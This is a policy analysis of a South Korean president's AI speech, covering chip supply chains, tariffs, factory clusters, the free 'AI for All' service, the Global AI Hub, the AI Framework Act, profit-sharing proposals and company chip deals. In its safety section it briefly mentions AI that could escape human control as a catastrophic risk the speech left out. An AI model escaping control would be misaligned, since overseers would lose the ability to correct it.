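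Even the memory is not entirely Korean. Each HBM stack has a bottom layer that handles communication with the processor, and TSMC makes that layer for SK hynix's HBM4. If TSMC stopped work, SK hynix would lose this component as well as its main route to customers. Samsung would lose only the route, because it makes the layer in its own factories.

Both Korean companies also need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Under its June plan, the government wants to turn the south-east into a centre for materials, components and equipment. That may reduce dependence on some foreign suppliers, but no Korean company is close to building a machine like ASML's. By the definition used here, ASML is more irreplaceable than Samsung or SK hynix because its customers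 have no alternative supplier, even in the long run.

Energy disruption is the most direct threat to the promise about crises. South Korea imports more than nine-tenths of its energy, much of it by sea from the Middle East. Chanlett-Avery and Lee wrote in July 2026 that the war with Iran had significantly disrupted the country's energy markets. Chip plants run day and night, and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers being made. President Lee's "national safeguard" would have to include fuel reserves and a strong grid as well as more factories.

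### American plants and tariffs

The United States wants more of this production on its own soil. If Samsung and SK hynix build there, the companies may stay irreplaceable while South Korea becomes less so.

Samsung told Texas in 2022 that it might build 11 plants there over 20 years for $192.1 billion, as Asia Business Daily's *260 Trillion Won Investment Plan Submitted in 2022* reported in January 2026. The newspaper said Samsung faced a dilemma because American plants are expensive and the Yongin project had since gained momentum. Samsung's June plan suggests where its priority lies in memory. SK hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack and package HBM, but it intends to ship the memory chips for it from Korea.

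Tariffs are Washington's main means of pressure. In January 2026 President Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI processors and left open a broader tariff on chips. Days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said memory makers could either pay a 100% tariff or build in America. South Korea had some protection from a joint statement of November 2025, in which Washington promised it chip terms at least as good as those of any country with a comparable chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. But Taiwan's exemptions, agreed in January 2026, depend on how much its companies build in the United States, so equal terms for South Korea may come with the same condition.

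A tariff would also test Lee's claim. If American buyers can't get enough HBM elsewhere, they will pay most of the tariff, and their data centres will cost more. They couldn't easily switch to Micron, which is short of capacity. Micron also makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so a general chip tariff would apply to its imports too. This gives South Korea bargaining power for now. But a tariff that lasted many years would give every memory maker a reason to build its next plant in America.

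### Progress by December 2026

Most of the memory South Korea adds over the next two years will come from plants that predate the June plan. SK hynix began building the first of its four Yongin plants in February 2025, and Samsung decided in November 2025 to go ahead with the structure of a new line at Pyeongtaek, its main chip site.

The government changed the schedule in June. Herald Business reported that Samsung was to bring its Yongin production forward by seven years and SK hynix by 12. Samsung's site there still needed basic groundwork in the autumn. Construction of the complex was due to begin in October, amid disputes with landowners over compensation (Ko, 2026, *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*).

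The southwestern plants are further off. Samsung's chairman cited electricity, water, workers and incentives as reasons for choosing Gwangju (The Korea Times, 2026). On 6 July the president's chief of staff said the companies preferred the site of Gwangju's military airport (Financial News, *800 Trillion Won Semiconductor Cluster to Be Built on Gwangju Military Airport*, 2026). Aircraft were still flying from the base that week. *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk* (Nam, 2026) describes relocating the base and supplying water and power as risks to the timetable.

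*Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational* (Chiang, 2026) reports a target of having four plants running within four years, which industry experts called a race against time. Land, power, water and staff would all have to be ready at the same time. Four years looks unlikely because the air force still has to leave the site and the companies have not committed to a starting date.

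The government also wants to double DRAM production capacity within five years, which means growth of about 15% a year. That is close to the industry's usual pace if capacity means the amount of memory produced, because manufacturers keep fitting more memory on each wafer, but it is much harder if capacity means the number of wafers. Bank of America estimated in July that SK hynix might add only a sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028 (TechNews, *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？*, 2026). SK hynix itself warned that speeding up construction would still not meet the demand it expects from AI (Wang, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, 2026). Lee's promise to prevent shortages is therefore unlikely to come true this decade unless demand falls.

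Workers have leverage for the same reason the country does, because nobody else can quickly replace what they make. Samsung's largest union held the company's first strike in July 2024, with little visible effect on output. The boom then drew attention to how profits were shared. In September 2025 SK hynix agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses, which gave Samsung's unions a benchmark for their own pay. A long strike at either company during a shortage would be the kind of crisis Lee promised to withstand, and extra factories would not help if the same union represented their workers.

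Most of the AI hub has not been built. South Korea has about 2.6 gigawatts of data centres, and the government wants 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. Builders are due to start on the first large group by the first half of 2028. The companies' cost estimates are hard to compare. GS Group plans 2.4 gigawatts for about 30 trillion won, while SK's plan costs more than five times as much per gigawatt. GS's estimate probably leaves out the processors, which are the most expensive part.

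Electricity may be the tightest limit on the pledge. Data centres drawing 18.4 gigawatts would use almost a fifth as much power as the country did at its peak in August 2024, and the new chip plants would need many gigawatts more. The government plans underground cables for Yongin and a mix of renewable and nuclear power for the southwest. Power lines in South Korea have often taken longer to build than the factories they serve, partly because of local opposition. If the new lines are also late, the data centres and the memory plants will compete for the same electricity.

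## How did Lee propose to make South Korea the fastest user of AI?

Lee proposed to open South Korea's factories, cities and logistics centres to companies that want to try out AI in the real world, and to give all 50 million citizens a free AI service, AI for All. He expected early use to produce data, which would lead to better systems and more demand. South Korea has the most industrial robots per factory worker of any country, and about 23 million of its people use generative AI. But hardly any of its small manufacturers use AI in production, and AI for All had not launched by early December 2026.

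### The loop

In the speech, Lee called this process a "virtuous cycle". He named no particular factory or city, but a shipyard that uses cameras to inspect its welds can serve as an example:

1. The yard installs the system early, while it still makes many mistakes.
2. Human inspectors correct the mistakes, and each correction is a new training example.
3. The developer retrains the system, which then misses fewer bad welds.
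4. The yard saves money and adds cameras to more production lines. Other yards buy the system too, and their inspectors produce more data.

The loop stops if any step fails, and the National AI Strategy Committee described problems with the first two steps in its February 2026 action plan. Small manufacturers have trouble getting processors and little experience with cloud computing, so they cannot easily bear the cost and risk of starting. The committee asked the government to give these manufacturers vouchers. It also said that South Korea was still poorly equipped to lead in physical AI, despite its strength in manufacturing and robot hardware.

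Data is harder, because nobody can use a company's unpublished records without its consent. A shipyard's welding records reveal how it builds ships, so the shipyard has good reason to refuse. The committee recommended tax credits for companies that share data. It also found that the country's 200 or so data platforms lacked common standards and held out-of-date material. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to write standard contracts and security rules that let companies share data without giving away trade secrets (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*).

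Privacy law limits the supply of personal data. The committee wants to change the law so that developers can train on original personal data, not just versions with identifying details removed. That would help the third step but could hurt the first, since people may avoid a service they don't trust with their medical history.

Even if the loop works, it may not benefit South Korea for long. If the shipyard buys its system from an American company and lets that company keep the corrections, the company can sell the improved version to shipyards in China. The Korean yard still gets better welds, but it loses its lead. Whether the company can do this depends on the contract, which is one reason the agreements that Hyundai and Naver made with American companies matter.

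Lee also treated the data loops for chatbots and factory AI as one, but conversations with a chatbot will do little to help a robot weld. Foreign companies have far more chatbot data, since ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. South Korea has a better chance in chips, cars, ships and batteries, where its factories produce data that few other countries have.

### Is South Korea already the fastest?

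Lee said that South Korean companies and citizens "are the fastest to embrace new technologies". For individuals, this is truer of growth in AI use than of current use. Microsoft estimated that about 31% of working-age South Koreans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, slightly more than in the United States (28%) but about half the share in the United Arab Emirates (64%) or Singapore (61%). South Korea ranked 18th, up seven places in six months.

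The Korean government's own estimate is higher, at 44.5% of the population, or about 23 million people, according to Nam (2026) in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap between them does not measure growth. Most of these users use foreign services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

South Korea's heavy use of robots is the best evidence for Lee's claim about industry. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in South Korea in 2023, more than in any other country and over six times the world average of 162. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements without any AI, and they are concentrated in the electronics and car industries. The figure shows that large Korean manufacturers automate readily, but it is weak evidence about smaller ones.

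In a 2024 survey of 500 companies by the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, 49% of large companies and 29% of small ones said they used AI. Among manufacturers of all sizes, the figure was 24%. When the Ministry of SMEs and Startups asked small and medium-sized manufacturers about AI in manufacturing itself, about 0.1% had it, which is around 160 of the country's roughly 160,000 such companies. The chamber probably counted office uses such as drafting documents, which don't contribute to Lee's factory loop.

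### What happened when the state last did this

South Korea has already run a large programme to put new technology into factories. From 2014 the government paid up to half the cost of "smart factory" systems, which use sensors and software to track production. In December 2018 it set a target of 30,000 smart factories by the end of 2022, and it reached 30,144.

The ministry surveyed about 5,000 companies that had joined by 2017. On average they reported 30% higher productivity and 16% lower costs. These figures probably overstate the scheme's benefits, because companies that apply for such a scheme tend to be more ambitious than others, and the survey had no comparison group.

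About three-quarters of the factories stayed at the basic level, where software records what the machines do but does not control them. The government can pay a company to install a system, but the company has to reorganise its work to get much out of it. The programme took eight years to reach less than a fifth of small and medium-sized manufacturers, and AI changes much faster than that.

The government is watching for a similar problem with its processors. In 2027 it will share out 16,832 of them among model developers, ministries, companies and universities. *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"* (최, 2026) reports that a recipient using 20% or less of its capacity for the first two months will have to submit a plan for using more. If use stays low, the government may take the processors back. The rule should reduce waste, but it also favours organisations that already have data and staff.

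### AI for All

Lee promised to launch AI for All "toward the end of this year" and to bring AI into administration, welfare and education. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had opened bidding for the project by 15 July, before he spoke, and planned to run it through 2030.

The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the project, and private companies build and run the services. Each company must offer a general chatbot and a "public AI agent", which finds government services a person is entitled to, checks their eligibility and applies on their behalf. The essential functions must be free and without usage limits, but companies may charge for specialised features or show advertising. *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026) reports these rules from a briefing for bidders on 21 July.

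On 28 August the ministry chose three groups out of six applicants. 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작*, describe their plans:

| Leader | Where people can use it | Korean models | Planned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | App, phone calls, text messages | SK Telecom's A.X K2 and others | 83 kinds of official certificate; medical appointments |
| KT | App, the search portal Daum, KT's television service | KT, Upstage, Motif and others | Search and recommendations; links to shopping and property services |
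| Kakao | The messaging app KakaoTalk, phone calls | Kakao's Kanana, LG's EXAONE | Bookings, applications and payments; a marketplace for other companies' agents |

Kakao can reach the public most easily. About 49 million people use KakaoTalk and would not need to install anything, according to *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'* (박, 2026). SK Telecom's phone and text service may matter more for older people who don't use apps.

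At least half of the AI use in each service must come from Korean models, and at least 30% from Korean models made by other companies. The two add up to the 80% that officials presented on 20 July, but they can overlap. An official explained at the briefing that a company without its own model can satisfy both rules by getting half of its output from another Korean developer. The guaranteed Korean share is therefore closer to 50%. The rules allow foreign models only for functions that Korean ones handle badly, such as difficult reasoning.

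### Can the government afford unlimited use?

The science ministry's 2027 budget proposal set aside 250 billion won (about $165 million) for AI for All. The ministry expects the money to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 processors and support about 10 million users a day, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026). That is 25,000 won (about $16) a year per daily user, compared with about $240 a year for a standard ChatGPT subscription.

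By Nam's own estimate, far fewer processors might be enough. One B200 running a medium-sized model can produce about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Nam assumed that each person would ask four questions a day and get 500-token answers, and that peak demand would be six times the average. On those assumptions, 256 processors could serve 18.4 million people a day.

The ministry's figures allow about 14 times as much computing per user, but the ministry will probably need much of that margin. Some Korean models are several times larger than the one in Nam's example, and agents use many more tokens than chatbots because they work through a task in steps. Heavy users of paid services may also switch to a free one.

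Still, cost looks unlikely to stop the project. If all 23 million Koreans who use generative AI used the service every day, it would cost about 575 billion won by the ministry's ratio, or 6% of the ministry's AI budget for 2027. Parliament passed that budget on 2 December with the AI total unchanged at 9.4 trillion won. The ministry had proposed spending three times as much on developing top models and technology as on AI services and use, although Lee's pledge was about use.

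### Where the launch stood in early December

The ministry was due to launch all three services on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). That would meet Lee's deadline, but preparation fell behind. The companies were supposed to begin public testing in September, but *국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다* (김, 2026) reported that the test had slipped to October. On 1 December, only people involved with the services were using the trial versions, so the companies will have little experience with ordinary users when the services open to the whole country.

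The first version will also do less than the rules set out. The head of the agency that manages the project said on 26 November that it would mainly offer chatbots in 2026, and that train booking and alerts about public benefits would follow in 2027. His agency and the companies were still discussing privacy and ways to stop an AI agent from acting improperly. Bae, the science minister, expects the finished version at the end of 2027.

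Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). The next day he said its quality would match that of global companies' services. Both claims look optimistic. In August the best Korean model scored about 75% as high as the leading Claude Opus model on a benchmark. The companies have had time to improve their models since then and can use foreign models for the hardest tasks, but foreign services have improved too.

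Lee saw that people would need a reason to switch, so at the same cabinet meeting he suggested a "data dividend" that would reward them for using the service, since their use improves it. He compared users to the fans who helped make the pop group BTS successful. The dividend would pay users for the second step of his loop, but it could also reward pointless questions, which cost money to answer and don't improve the service.

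The project's target is at least 10 million monthly users, according to *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동* (박, 2026). That is a fifth of the population and fewer than half of the Koreans who already use generative AI. With KakaoTalk as one of the entry points, the companies could reach the target with people who try the service once a month, so daily use would be a better test. Haggard makes a related point about access. A government can deliver access by choosing operators and supplying processors, but whether people gain depends on what AI does to their work and to decisions about them.

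### Is a country of 50 million a big enough market?

South Korea is a good but not decisive market for companies that sell AI models. If all 23 million users paid $20 a month, they would spend about $5.5 billion a year. Actual spending is surely much lower, though OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. Altman and Amodei had something to lose from the pledge, because AI for All gives people a free alternative to their companies' subscriptions and reserves at least half of its own use for Korean models.

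Nvidia gains more, because Korean models run on its processors too. The ministry planned to spend 3.85 trillion won (about $2.5 billion) in 2027 on 10,000 next-generation Nvidia processors to develop a frontier model. That is 15 times the budget of AI for All, but only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending January 2026.

Lee's promise of a "new engine for demand" for the whole industry is therefore an exaggeration where consumers are concerned. His offer of a test bed is stronger because its value does not depend on population. A robotics company that gets its machines working in a Korean shipyard or battery plant can sell them worldwide. To make that offer attractive, South Korea needs manufacturers that will let outsiders into their factories and share what they learn. So far, very few smaller manufacturers have any AI in production to learn from.

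## What did the speech promise other countries and ordinary citizens?

Lee promised to help other countries build AI that suits them, and he promised South Koreans safe AI and a share of its economic gains. The help for other countries is supposed to come mainly through the Global AI Hub, which by early December 2026 had the backing of nine international organisations but no site. South Korea has a general law on AI, but the government put off fines for at least the law's first year. The government has not decided how to share the gains, and critics attacked a cash payment that the leader of Lee's party proposed in November.

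### What the Global AI Hub is

The Hub would be a campus in South Korea where staff of international organisations work with governments, universities and companies. They would apply AI to problems such as climate change, disease, hunger and unemployment.

On 17 March 2026 South Korea's science ministry signed a letter of intent in Geneva with six UN agencies, according to Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026). The agencies deal with labour, migration, telecommunications, health, food and development. The UN's environment, refugee and children's agencies joined them at a ceremony in Seoul on 21 May. DigitalToday's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations* adds that five development banks, including the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, also took part. These banks finance projects in poorer countries.

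A letter of intent doesn't oblige anyone to send money or staff. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026) pointed out in March that South Korea had not yet secured a UN institution and still needed to make a credible legal and financial offer. UN agencies usually want to settle their legal immunity, tax status and who pays for the building before they post staff to a new country.

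### What a participating country would receive

The partners asked the Hub to help developing countries with AI policy and technical standards, share data and models between countries, and develop and try out tools. Koo Yun-cheol, then finance minister, said in May that a second hub, run by the development banks, would provide financing.

Suppose Kenya wants AI that helps rural clinics find tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Under this plan, it might work as follows:

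1. World Health Organization staff at the Hub work out with Kenya's health ministry what the tool must do and how to test it.
2. A team adapts an existing model to the clinics' equipment and languages.
3. A few clinics try it, and the Hub shares the results with other countries.
4. A development bank finances the tool's spread to the rest of the country, probably with a loan.

Kenya would therefore get advice and a tested tool from the Hub, but it would probably have to borrow most of the money to use the tool widely.

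### Money, site and progress

The science ministry asked for 19.5 billion won (about $13 million) for the Hub in 2027, according to *정부, AI중심대학 18곳서 67곳으로 확대… AI 포용 예산 1.17조 편성* (김, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the ministry's AI budget and a thirteenth of what it set aside for AI for All. Split among the nine organisations, it would be about $1.4 million each. This could pay for a small staff and some trials, but not for deploying AI across many countries, so the Hub's results will depend largely on the banks.

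Parliament had already provided 500 million won in April 2026 to choose a site for the hub, as 전자신문's *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동* (2026) reported. Cities are competing to host it. Incheon, west of Seoul, already hosts 15 international organisations, including the Green Climate Fund, according to Herald Business. It also has a digital centre that the World Bank (2025) launched with South Korea in December 2025. Incheon officials expected the ministry to invite bids in December and choose a site around February 2027, according to 김's *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (2026).

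On 19 October, at the World Bank's first AI and digital summit outside the United States, Science Minister Bae told ministers and officials from more than 50 countries that the Hub would launch "soon" (박, 2026, *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시*). The government could open an office before it has a campus, but the Hub looks unlikely to be working until well into 2027.

South Korea is also strengthening its AI diplomacy through a task force on international cooperation. The National AI Strategy Committee started it on 2 December under Ha Jung-woo, as 이 (2026) reported in *국가AI위, 글로벌 AI 전략협력 TF 출범*. The Asia-Pacific AI hub in the national action plan is a separate project with a similar name.

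### Is help for poorer countries an investment?

Lee said support for developing countries should do more than narrow the gap in access to AI. He called it an investment in "shared prosperity" that would produce skilled people, ideas, services and markets. The reasoning seems to be that people will use AI more if it works in their language, that local companies will then build services on it, and that those services will need chips and data centres.

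South Korea has a good reason to want this, because its companies earn about two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue and so gain from AI use almost anywhere, whoever makes the model. But they would gain just as much if the United States or China paid for the help. Lee shows that South Korea benefits from a larger market, but not that it would recover what it spends.

Low- and lower-middle-income countries are also a small market for their population, with nearly half the world's people but only about a tenth of its economic output. While memory factories are running at full capacity, a new buyer in Nairobi mostly pushes up prices, and a large American cloud company can easily outbid it. Helping poorer countries build AI will do little for Korean chip sales until the new factories open.

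South Korea's history is the best evidence for President Lee's case. In The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026), Lee Hyoung-il, Koo's successor, recalls that the country once received aid and offers to share that experience with developing countries. South Korea did become a large market for the countries that had helped it, but that took decades, which is reasonable for a government but much too long for most of the executives President Lee was addressing.

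In *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (전자신문, 2026), Kim Dong-hwan, head of the Korean AI company 42Maru, argued before the speech that the Hub could end up as a diplomatic symbol if it had no link to Korean industry. He wanted Korean companies to have their own route into the Hub's projects and into international public contracts.

That would bring South Korea a more direct return, but it could make the help worse. The OECD has long estimated that aid costs 15–30% more when the recipient has to buy from the donor's companies. Countries could also turn to Chinese companies, which let anyone download capable models for free. South Korea would do better to let its companies compete for the Hub's contracts, even if they lose some.

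### The AI Framework Act

President Lee began the fourth pledge with the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Chanlett-Avery and Lee date its enactment to January 2025, the month of promulgation. In the official English text of the speech, "last January" refers to January 2026, when the act took effect.

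The Act covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, including foreign companies whose AI affects users in South Korea. It exempts AI used only for defence or national security. The heaviest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in fields such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending.

| Who must act | Main duties |
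|---|---|
| Companies offering generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI; label generated content, and make the label obvious on realistic fakes |
| Companies offering high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results where technically possible, provide human supervision and keep records |
| Developers of the most powerful AI systems | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for accidents and report to the science ministry |
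| Large foreign AI companies with no office in South Korea | Appoint a representative in the country |

A company can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, if it fails to tell users about the AI, fails to appoint a representative or disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and unlike the Korean Act, it bans some uses of AI outright. A $20,000 fine is negligible for OpenAI or Samsung, so large companies will comply mainly to protect their reputations and their relations with the government.

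The ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. During this grace period, it planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. When Lee offered to share South Korea's efforts with the world, the law had been in force for six months and the ministry had not begun to impose fines.

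In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the law took effect, only 2% said they had a proper plan for complying. Many worried that its definitions were vague. Civil society groups, by contrast, thought the law was too weak because it mostly protects the "users" of AI, who are often organisations.

If a company buys software that ranks job applicants, for example, the company is the user, and most of the Act's duties fall on the software's seller. An applicant the software rejects is only an "affected person". The Act states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but it doesn't clearly require the employer to provide one. This is a serious gap in a law that Lee presented as part of a promise to leave no one behind.

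### The AI Universal Basic Society

Lee wants an AI Universal Basic Society, in which AI strengthens basic rights and benefits small companies, shopkeepers and vulnerable people. In the speech, he doesn't promise a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that he supported earlier in his career, though the word "universal" may remind English readers of it. He also doesn't say which new rights people would have, or what they could do if the government failed to provide them.

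His ministers have used the term differently. In October Bae described the AI Basic Society as a policy to ensure that anyone in the country can use AI. The next day, the finance minister spoke of a "global AI basic society" in which no country or person misses out on the technology's benefits. Access to AI is much easier to provide than rights, and a patient with a free chatbot can still wait months for a doctor.

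The government's priorities are clearer in the 2027 budget proposal, where the science ministry does more to produce AI experts than to help people who struggle with the technology. The ministry put 1.17 trillion won into an "AI inclusive society", 20% more than in 2026, and a large part of this pays for training specialists. The number of universities with special funding to reorganise their teaching around AI would rise from 18 to 67, at a cost of 185 billion won. The ministry would spend 106 billion won on AI services for villages and other local areas, but only 14.6 billion won on basic digital skills courses for the public. These sums leave out most of what the state spends on schools and hospitals.

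### Who should share in the chip boom?

Lee said that South Korea was "actively deliberating on a new model of distribution" so that the benefits of AI would not stay with a privileged few. He named no tax, fund or payment. He said that no country had a complete answer yet and that South Korea would experiment and look for solutions with others.

Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, had already proposed a national dividend in May 2026, funded by the extra tax revenue from the AI boom. He argued that AI profits naturally become concentrated among a few, and pointed to Norway, which put its oil revenue into a state investment fund and uses the returns for society as a whole (Financial News, 2026). Markets reacted badly, and the presidential office said these were his personal views, according to AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*.

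The idea came back on 30 November. Kim Min-seok, who leads the Democratic Party and was prime minister at the time of the Hub's May ceremony, wrote that the government should consider paying a national dividend or "K-Bonus" from excess tax revenue when real incomes are falling and domestic demand is weak. Excess revenue is tax collected beyond the budget forecast, and in 2026 much of it came from Samsung and SK hynix. Edaily's *또 김용범 국민배당금?* (2026) noted the similarity to the May proposal.

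Critics raised several objections:

- **It is populism.** Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the People Power Party, made this charge, as Insight's *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박* (2026) reported. The newspaper Segye Ilbo, in an editorial (2026), called the proposal a sign of chronic addiction to public spending.
- **The money is temporary.** 전자신문's *'반도체 호황' 삼전닉스 덕에 '더 걷힌 세금'* (2026) describes the argument that a passing windfall should go to future industries and sound public finances.
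- **There is no easy way to pay for it.** It was too late to add a cash programme to the 2027 budget, wrote 이 (2026), in *'K보너스' 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나*. A bill then before parliament would create a fund of more than 100 trillion won from excess revenue, which could in theory support an extra budget in early 2027. But a fiscal researcher said the fund's flexible spending rules could not cover a new nationwide payment, according to Kim (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*.

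Kim Min-seok replied that the state and the public had contributed to the chip industry's success, and the government has indeed long helped the industry with tax breaks, land and infrastructure. But the tax already gives the public a share of the profits, and the dispute is about whether households or the government should spend it. On funding, his party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, said the party could consider an extra budget.

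The strongest objection is that the money is temporary, but how much this matters depends on the type of payment. Samsung and SK hynix both lost money on chips in 2023, so promising everyone a yearly payment from the companies' taxes would be reckless. A single bonus carries less risk because the government pays it only after the money has arrived. A fund like Norway's is safer still, but it pays out much less each year.

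Suppose the government had exactly 100 trillion won for 51 million people:

- If it paid out everything at once, each person would get about 1.96 million won (roughly $1,300).
- If it invested the money and spent 3% a year, as Norway's rule roughly allows, each person's share would be about 59,000 won (roughly $39) a year.

Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, more than 200 times as much per person as the Korean fund would. Its returns go into the government's budget instead of being sent to people as cash. The Korean fund could help pay for public services, but its dividend would be too small to live on.

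A third idea is Lee's own "data dividend" for users of AI for All, but he gave no amount. None of these proposals would give citizens a direct stake in AI companies, although Altman had recommended something closer to that when he spoke to Lee in San Francisco. A K-Bonus would also do little for someone who loses a job to AI, because the bonus depends on chip profits and could disappear while the person is still out of work.

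### What the speech says about safety

Lee treated safety as a matter of putting AI to good use. He hoped to share with other countries South Korea's efforts to bring "safe, trustworthy AI systems" into industry and daily life, and he invited them to work toward "harmonious coexistence" between humans and AI.

Lee didn't discuss catastrophic risks in the speech, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. He proposed no limits on development, no tests before release and no conditions under which a company should stop. He also didn't mention South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in 2024 to study such risks.

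His guests would have been familiar with these subjects. At a summit that South Korea hosted with Britain in May 2024, under Lee's predecessor, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and Naver all signed, and the heads of all four sat onstage in San Francisco. Lee did not ask them how they were keeping that promise, probably because he was there to attract investment.

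On paper, the AI Framework Act goes further than the speech on catastrophic risk. Its duties for the most powerful systems apply to those trained with more than 10^26 calculations that also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. When the law took effect, the ministry said no model in the world qualified, although outside estimates already put several above the computing threshold. Mythos 5, which the US government restricted in June on national security grounds, seems an obvious candidate. If the ministry decides that even that model falls outside the rules, the Act will do no more about catastrophic risk than the speech did.

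## How is the speech connected to the $950 billion of company deals?

Lee announced a "major AI investment initiative" in the speech but never mentioned $950 billion. His policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, gave that figure at a briefing late that evening. Most of it is revenue that SK and Samsung hope to get from selling memory chips to American companies over five years. In San Francisco the companies mainly signed letters of intent and memorandums, which normally don't oblige anyone to buy anything. By the end of October 2026, SK hynix had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 customers and Samsung with 10, but neither company said how much of the $950 billion these cover.

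### What adds up to $950 billion

Kim's total consists of $750 billion of advanced memory chips that SK Group is to supply to Nvidia and other technology companies, and $200 billion of business that Samsung and Broadcom are to do in memory and chip manufacturing. It therefore excludes the data centres, robots and self-driving cars, which Kim listed separately, according to *靑 "삼성·SK, 9500억달러 반도체 협력"...한미 'AI 혈맹' 구축* (송, 2026).

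Kim also told reporters, "This is not an investment." He called the agreements advance orders, in which customers promise to buy larger volumes if the Korean companies produce them, according to The Korea Herald. Lee's word "investment" therefore fits the data centre projects better than the $950 billion.

SK described its share differently. The Asia Business Daily's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership* reports that the $750 billion covers data centres as well as chips, and that the partners are Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Science Minister Bae also included data centres but attributed the whole $750 billion to Nvidia, according to Edaily. He was probably simplifying, since Nvidia and SK put their own package at "$500-billion-plus".

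The June plan allows a rough estimate of how much of the $750 billion is for memory. SK's data centres in that plan cost roughly $46 billion per gigawatt, and its San Francisco projects total about 4 gigawatts (2 with Nvidia, 1 with Anthropic and perhaps 1 with AWS).

- If the $750 billion includes the full cost of all four gigawatts, about $184 billion is for data centres and $566 billion for memory.
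- If it includes none of that cost, the whole sum is for memory, as Kim said.

Adding the Broadcom business brings expected chip sales to between about $770 billion and $950 billion. The lower figure may be more accurate, because SK knows better than Kim what it counted.

The total may also include some memory twice. SK hynix sells HBM to Nvidia, Nvidia builds it into processors, and SK Telecom buys those processors for its data centres. If SK added its memory sales to the cost of its data centres, it counted the same chips once as memory and again as part of a processor.

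Most of the $200 billion Broadcom deal is probably for memory, although Bae called it a foundry partnership, meaning that Samsung would manufacture chips Broadcom designs. Samsung's chip division earned 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter, of which 140.7 trillion came from memory, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. At that rate, the rest comes to about $19 billion a year. Broadcom's business would average $40 billion a year, so if it were all foundry work, Samsung would have to triple its non-memory chip business.

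### Three sums that are easy to confuse

Newspapers reported the $950 billion alongside two larger sums from the speech. Kim equated $950 billion with 1,375 trillion won, which is about 1,447 won to the dollar. At that rate, the three compare as follows:

| Sum | In won | In dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June investment plan | 4,700 trillion | $3.2 trillion | What Samsung and SK plan to spend, in Samsung's case up to 2040 |
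| Figure in the speech | Over 20 quadrillion | Over $13.8 trillion | What the companies behind the initiative are worth |
| Kim's total | 1,375 trillion | $950 billion | Mostly expected chip sales over five years |

Adding these figures up makes no sense because they overlap. If SK hynix builds a plant at Yongin and sells the memory made there to Nvidia, the June plan includes the cost of the plant, the $950 billion includes the price of the memory, and both companies' market values include the profit that investors expect.

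The won values also change with the exchange rate. By late October a dollar bought only about 1,327 won, so $950 billion had fallen to about 1,260 trillion won even though the deals had not changed.

### What the companies signed

Most of the San Francisco agreements were letters of intent or memorandums, which usually leave price and volume to a later contract.

| Agreement | Announced value | Status in July 2026 |
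|---|---|---|
| SK Group and Nvidia | Over $500 billion | Letters of intent |
| SK hynix and Microsoft | No separate figure | Plan for long-term supply of server memory |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | No separate figure; about 1 gigawatt | Memorandum |
| SK Telecom and AWS | No separate figure | Agreement to expand an existing partnership |
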